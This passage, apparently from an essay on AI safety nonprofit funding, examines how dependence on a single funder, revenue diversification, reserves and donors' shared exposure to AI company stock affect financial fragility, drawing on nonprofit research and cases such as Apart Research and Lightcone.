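The manual prefers performers' reports because performers know more about how the money was used. A funder knows what it promised, but may not know how much the recipient spent that year, whether all of it went on research or how much went to a subcontractor. However, performers don't always know where the money originally came from. The manual's 2002 edition preferred to trace funds to their original source, but accepted an intermediary, such as Germany's main research funding body, as the source when the money had come from several places and nobody had earmarked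 it. For AI safety, the equivalent would be to trace a grant through a donor-advised fund with one known adviser, and to accept Astralis as the source of its grants, because its money comes from well over a dozen donors and none dominates.

Governments also publish a separate series based on their budgets, called government budget allocations for R&D. It comes out sooner than the performers' figures and shows the purposes each government intends to fund, such as health or defence. The two series differ even for government money, because budgets can include payments to research bodies abroad, follow a different financial year and contain money that performers will spend later. Statisticians publish both and explain the differences.

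In the United States, the National Science Foundation bases its national R&D totals on reports from the organizations that do the work, but it also surveys federal agencies about what they fund. The agencies have often reported giving companies much more R&D money than the companies reported receiving from them. Timing explains part of this, since agencies may report money when they commit it and companies when they spend it. Agencies and companies can also disagree about which contracts count as research, and a subcontractor may not know that its customer is using federal money.

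A survey of AI safety organizations could borrow the basic question from these surveys: how much did you spend on your own work last year, and who provided the money? Unlike a question about revenue, it would count money for later research only in the year the research happens, under the manual's rules. Redwood Research recorded almost no revenue in 2024 but spent $2.9 million, probably mostly from earlier grants. The survey would attribute that spending to the funders who provided the money.

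R&D surveys have two advantages that a survey of AI safety organizations would lack. National statistical offices usually must by law keep answers confidential, and in many countries they can require large companies to reply. They also rarely need to identify single funders, because their tables group sources into broad sectors such as business and government. A survey of AI safety organizations would have to ask about the largest funder, the question they are most likely to leave blank.

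## Whether a high share from one funder predicts financial trouble

An organization that gets 80 percent of its revenue from one funder seems likely to fail if that funder leaves, so people usually take a high top-funder share as a sign of fragility. Researchers have argued for decades about whether nonprofits with concentrated revenue are weaker. Most of their studies measure how revenue is divided among types, such as donations, fees and government grants, so they provide little evidence about dependence on a single funder.

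### How the largest nonprofits raised their money

The best-known study of large nonprofits seems to show that concentration does no harm. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Fine (2007) found that only 144 of the more than 200,000 US nonprofits opened since 1970 had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most of the 144 had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of funder, such as companies or government.

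The consultancy Bridgespan repeated the exercise in 2024 for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, with 297 nonprofits founded since 1990. Of these, 269 got at least 60 percent of their revenue from one category, and that category supplied 90 percent on average. Government was the main category for 40 percent of the 269, fees and other earned income for 30 percent, and companies for 14 percent. For nonprofits that want to grow, Bridgespan recommended concentrating on one or two categories.

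The sample can't support that advice on its own because it leaves out concentrated nonprofits that stayed small or closed. The figure for large nonprofits may also reflect how nonprofits in general raise money. Bridgespan (2025) found that most small and midsize nonprofits also rely on one main funding category, and that this reliance isn't correlated with size. It acknowledged that the data alone can't show whether relying on one category is the best strategy.

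A nonprofit can also get most of its revenue from one category of funding and still have many funders. The Center for Sustainable Energy, one of Bridgespan's examples, gets about 80 percent of its revenue from state government contracts, but it works in a dozen states. Losing one state would hurt it much less than losing Coefficient Giving would hurt an organization that gets the same share of its revenue from Coefficient.

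The closest match to AI safety is a group of 33 large nonprofits funded mainly by philanthropy, which Bridgespan defined as gifts of $10,000 or more from foundations and individuals. The 2007 study had only two such nonprofits. Of the 33, 28 already existed ten years earlier, and 27 of those already relied mainly on philanthropy. Large gifts can therefore support an organization for a decade, though this group includes only organizations that survived. Bridgespan added that such organizations need multi-year commitments and may be financially vulnerable without them.

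### An index of revenue types

Researchers usually measure revenue concentration with the Hirschman-Herfindahl index. They square each revenue stream's share of the total and add up the squares. An organization with a single stream scores 1, and one with many small streams scores close to 0.

The concentration score depends on how finely the researcher divides revenue into streams. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, compare two organizations with revenue of $100 each. One has streams of $1, $49 and $50, and the other has $25, $25 and $50. If the researcher merges the first two streams, both organizations score 0.50. If all three stay separate, the scores are 0.490 and 0.375. Chikoto and colleagues also calculated the index with three, four, seven and thirteen streams for 103,701 US nonprofits in 2003. The versions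 with fewer streams often understated how strongly concentration was related to revenue volatility and to growth in financial capacity.

Even thirteen streams would not separate one foundation from another, because US tax data put direct gifts from individuals and foundations into the same stream. Northgate, the invented evaluator, had revenue of $2 million, including $1.2 million from the Alder Foundation and $350,000 from an AI company. The total for that stream would be the same if twelve foundations had each given $100,000 in place of Alder's gift.

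| Northgate | Alder gives $1.2m | Twelve foundations give $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Index by type (gifts, earned income, investments) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Index by payer, ignoring the smallest | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Top-funder share | 60% | 17.5% |

The index by type is identical in the two cases, although Northgate would be much safer with twelve foundations. Measures of concentration can also miss a change of funder. *A lack of response of the financial behaviors of biodiversity conservation nonprofits* acknowledges that its measure would not detect an organization's move from majority reliance on foundations to the same degree of reliance on government grants.

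### Studies of diversification and financial health

Research on revenue diversification has produced mixed results. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined decades of studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. In their summary of it, Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, they report that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes harms, and they consider the arguments on each side about even. One reason the results conflict is that "financial health" can mean growth, volatility, operating margin, assets or survival, and a strategy that steadies an organization's revenue may also slow its growth. Chikoto and colleagues similarly report that earlier studies associated diversification with more stability but less growth in capacity.

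Individual studies show how far apart the results can be:

- In an online survey of 170 nongovernmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa, those with four or more types of revenue had an 87 percent lower probability of financial vulnerability than those with one type. This is a large effect, but a single survey can't show whether diversification made organizations stronger or stronger organizations found it easier to diversify.
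- *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* reached the opposite conclusion for 11,335 US emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020. Diversification harmed their financial health.
- Choi, in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, a 2025 dissertation, used US data from 2004 to 2012. Diversification made revenue less volatile in normal times, but the effect shrank during the recession that began in 2008.

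Choi found that education, health care and human service organizations gained no significant stability from diversifying. Arts groups and groups for public and social benefit, which depend more on private donations, gained some before the recession. That advantage disappeared during the recession, and afterwards diversification made their revenue less stable. AI safety organizations probably resemble these groups more than they resemble hospitals, so having several kinds of donor may protect them least when the economy is doing badly.

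The effect also depends on which source of revenue replaces which. According to *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue*, an organization that diversifies by replacing earned income with donations can expect steadier but lower revenue, while one that diversifies by replacing investment income with donations can expect steadier and higher revenue. The same change in an organization's index could therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in its expected revenue.

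Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences* found that a nonprofit's dominant source of revenue predicted its profitability better than the number of its sources did. Researchers who modelled the survival of charities attributed the usual link between concentrated income and vulnerability to a specification error. In their model, the vulnerable charities were those that depended on grants.

If that holds for AI safety, nearly the whole field is vulnerable, since organizations like METR get almost all their revenue from grants and gifts. An organization funded by thirty foundations would share this weakness with one funded by a single foundation. But the model compares types of income, so it doesn't show whether relying on one foundation is riskier.

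A direct test would follow organizations after their largest funder left. Someone with access to the donor records that Duquette and colleagues used could find charities that lost a donor who had supplied at least half of their revenue, then compare their closure rate with that of similar charities whose donor stayed. Because donors often leave an organization that is already failing, those who stopped for unrelated reasons, such as death or bankruptcy, would give better evidence. The collapse of FTX is an obvious case to study, since it cut off many recipients at once for reasons unrelated to their work.

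### Apart Research's shortfall

Apart Research runs short research competitions and a programme that helps people around the world become AI safety researchers. In 2025 it appealed to the public for money when its funds had almost run out.

By its own account, Apart had one of the more diverse sets of funders among comparable organizations. It had event sponsors, paid research collaborations, large research grants and several general support grants of $90,000 to $400,000 each. But much of this money was restricted to specific research projects. For the community-building work central to its mission, Apart depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

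The Long-Term Future Fund, which was short of money, then rejected Apart's application because of the size of the request. Apart had been confident of a grant because it had exceeded the goals of its previous one, and it says its evaluator at the fund rated the application second highest of those the evaluator handled. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped.

Apart doesn't report each funder's share of its funding, but nothing in its account suggests that one funder dominated. The top funder's share of total revenue would probably have made Apart look fairly safe. The top funder's share of the money that could pay for community-building would have given a better warning, because Apart could not use research grants restricted to particular projects to fill the gap. Analysts could calculate both shares where accounts separate restricted from unrestricted income.

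The three funders were also less independent than they looked. Open Philanthropy had previously given the Long-Term Future Fund money to regrant, but had since moved away from doing so. This may be partly why the fund was short of money, in which case Open Philanthropy's decisions reduced Apart's income both directly and through the fund.

Apart's growth also contributed to the problem. It had expanded its budget by up to 50 percent in a year, assuming that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. Apart later thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. It also regretted not following its funders' finances and not spending more time with them in person. An organization asking for donations has reasons to blame its funders, so Apart's admissions of its own mistakes are probably the most reliable part of its account.

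Apart writes that other AI safety organizations depend just as heavily on a few funders and face similar cliffs, but it doesn't name any.

### Two organizations that lost a main funder

The Center for AI Safety survived losing Open Philanthropy's funding, which had made up about half of its revenue in 2022 and 2023. Its revenue fell by 36 percent in 2024, though part of the drop may be due to when it recorded earlier grants. Open Philanthropy's exit grant had given the center about a year's notice, and the center was widely known.

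Lightcone Infrastructure also survived the end of Open Philanthropy's support and was still operating in 2026. It raised $1.1 million from other donors in a month through a public appeal, but that was only 29 percent of the $3.75 million a year that its 2022 and 2023 grants from Open Philanthropy had averaged, so it would have had to cut its costs or find more donors.

Neither case shows what usually happens. Lightcone could appeal to LessWrong's readers, who include many potential donors, and few small projects have such an audience. Projects that closed after losing a funder are the least likely to appear in any list of cases, so losing one probably looks more survivable than it is.

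### Is concentration tolerable?

The usual argument for tolerating concentration is that each new source of revenue costs money, and that a six-person research group would do better to spend its time on research. An organization has to monitor and report on any contracts it adds, and a public appeal needs staff and software. Hung and Hager also describe "crowd-out", in which donors give less because they think an organization already has enough from elsewhere. Apart notes that nonprofits in other fields employ large fundraising teams, some of whose members earn $1.2 million a year.

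This argument is much weaker for adding a second foundation than for adding a second type of revenue, because most of the costs that researchers associate with diversification come from learning a new way to raise money. An organization that can write an application to Coefficient Giving already has most of the skills to write one to Longview Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Center for Sustainable Energy similarly sells the same expertise to many states.

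Supporters of concentration can also argue that a committed funder is steadier than many small donors. Redwood Research recorded almost no revenue in 2024, but Coefficient awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. A funder that knows an organization well can make a grant of that size faster than a dozen donors who don't. But an outsider can't tell a committed funder from one that is about to leave. The Center for AI Safety received a general support grant from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 and an exit grant six months later.

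Critics argue that relying on a dominant funder is risky because one grant officer with limited information can decide whether an organization survives, and a scandal at the funder would harm all its grantees at once. Grantees may also change their plans to suit the funder, which doesn't appear in their accounts as financial trouble. However, a foundation that knows it is an organization's only funder may take more care, for example by giving a year's notice before ending support. An exit grant can help a grantee whose funder has lost interest in it, but a bankrupt funder can't make one.

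Whether other funders could replace the money matters more than the general arguments on either side. Going by the figures in Manifund's funder bulletin, funders other than Coefficient gave about $157 million in 2025. If Coefficient dropped a single organization that received $5 million a year, the others could replace the money with about 3 percent of their giving. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety altogether, they would have to replace $409 million, or 2.6 times everything they gave. An organization that gets 80 percent of its money from Coefficient would struggle to replace it in the first case and have almost no hope of doing so in the second. The record of individual organizations therefore understates the risk to the field of depending on a big funder, because the organizations that survived looked for new money while the funder's other grantees still had theirs.

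### Reserves can reverse the ranking

An organization that loses its largest funder can keep operating for a while by spending its reserves. The comparison below uses two invented organizations, Larkfield and Marsh Street, whose revenue normally equals their spending.

| | Larkfield | Marsh Street |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue and spending | $2.4m | $2.4m |
| Top-funder share | 85% | 40% |
| Reserves | $3.6m (18 months of spending) | $0.4m (2 months) |
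| Monthly gap if the top funder leaves | $170,000 | $80,000 |
| Time until the reserves run out | 21 months | 5 months |

If Larkfield and Marsh Street lost their largest funders on the same day, Marsh Street would run out of money 16 months earlier, even though Larkfield's top-funder share is more than twice as high and is the only one above a 50 percent threshold.

Let m be an organization's reserves in months of spending and s its top-funder share. If the top funder leaves and spending and all other income stay the same, the reserves last m ÷ s months. The share still matters, since an organization at 80 percent needs twice the reserves of one at 40 percent to last equally long. Marsh Street could match Larkfield with about eight and a half months of spending in reserve.

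Published accounts allow a rough estimate of how long a nonprofit could keep operating after losing a funder. At the end of 2024, METR's net assets equalled about 8 months of that year's spending, and MIRI's about 28 months. Even if one funder had supplied all of METR's income and then stopped, METR could have continued for about 8 months at that rate. Net assets only approximate usable reserves, because they can include office equipment and money that a donor restricted to one project. Choi recommends that all nonprofits keep reserves, whatever their mix of revenue.

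The remaining term of the grant adds time. If Larkfield's main grant still had two years to run and the funder honoured it, Larkfield would have 24 months before it needed its reserves, and 45 months in total. But adding the remaining term to the reserves can overstate how long an organization could last, because one that recorded a three-year grant as revenue in the first year may already include the unpaid part in its net assets.

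That time helps only if it is long enough to find a replacement. Apart estimated that bringing in major donors from outside AI safety usually takes two years, so with five months, Marsh Street would have to depend on funders who already know it. Competition also lengthens the search. Apart reported that US cuts to public science funding in 2025 had led more researchers to ask foundations for money.

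An organization can also shorten the search for replacement funding by cutting its spending. If it gets half of its income from one funder, it can survive losing that funder by halving its budget, if its salaries and leases allow it. An organization that rents its office by the month and hires contractors can do this more easily than one with a ten-year lease, even if both get the same share of their income from their top funder.

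### Funders whose wealth moves together

A low share from the largest funder does little to protect an organization if its funders' money depends on the same assets. This is becoming a practical problem in AI safety because some of the largest potential donors own stock in AI companies.

TNW cites a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that puts the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10 percent of that each year would provide about $37 billion for all causes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Ransohoff's annual estimate could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave a larger share, but it would shrink just as quickly if valuations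 fell.

Suppose an evaluator gets a quarter of its revenue from the OpenAI Foundation, a quarter from a foundation set up by one of Anthropic's founders, a quarter from Anthropic employees and a quarter from a government. Its top-funder share is 25 percent. If AI shares lost half their value and the donors cut their gifts in proportion, it would lose 37.5 percent of its revenue. An evaluator with 75 percent of its revenue from one donor with no AI shares might lose nothing.

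TNW argues that a fall in AI valuations would cut the money for checking AI companies just as the need for checking them grew. The cut in funding follows from where the money comes from, although foundations can limit it by drawing on other assets. Whether the need would grow depends on why valuations fell. Independent testing might become more urgent if the cause was a serious accident, but less urgent if it was a slowdown in AI progress.

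Most philanthropic money for AI safety still comes from donors outside Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. New donors from those two companies would at first make the field's funding more varied. The fortunes may not be fully independent, though, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI. If the new donors' giving grows as projected, the share of a typical organization's funding that comes from its largest funder could fall every year while its exposure to AI share prices rises.

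An analyst could measure that exposure by adding up the shares of revenue that come from donors whose wealth depends on AI companies and from contracts with those companies. The analyst would have to trace each grant to its ultimate donor and find out what that donor owns, which recipients' accounts don't show.
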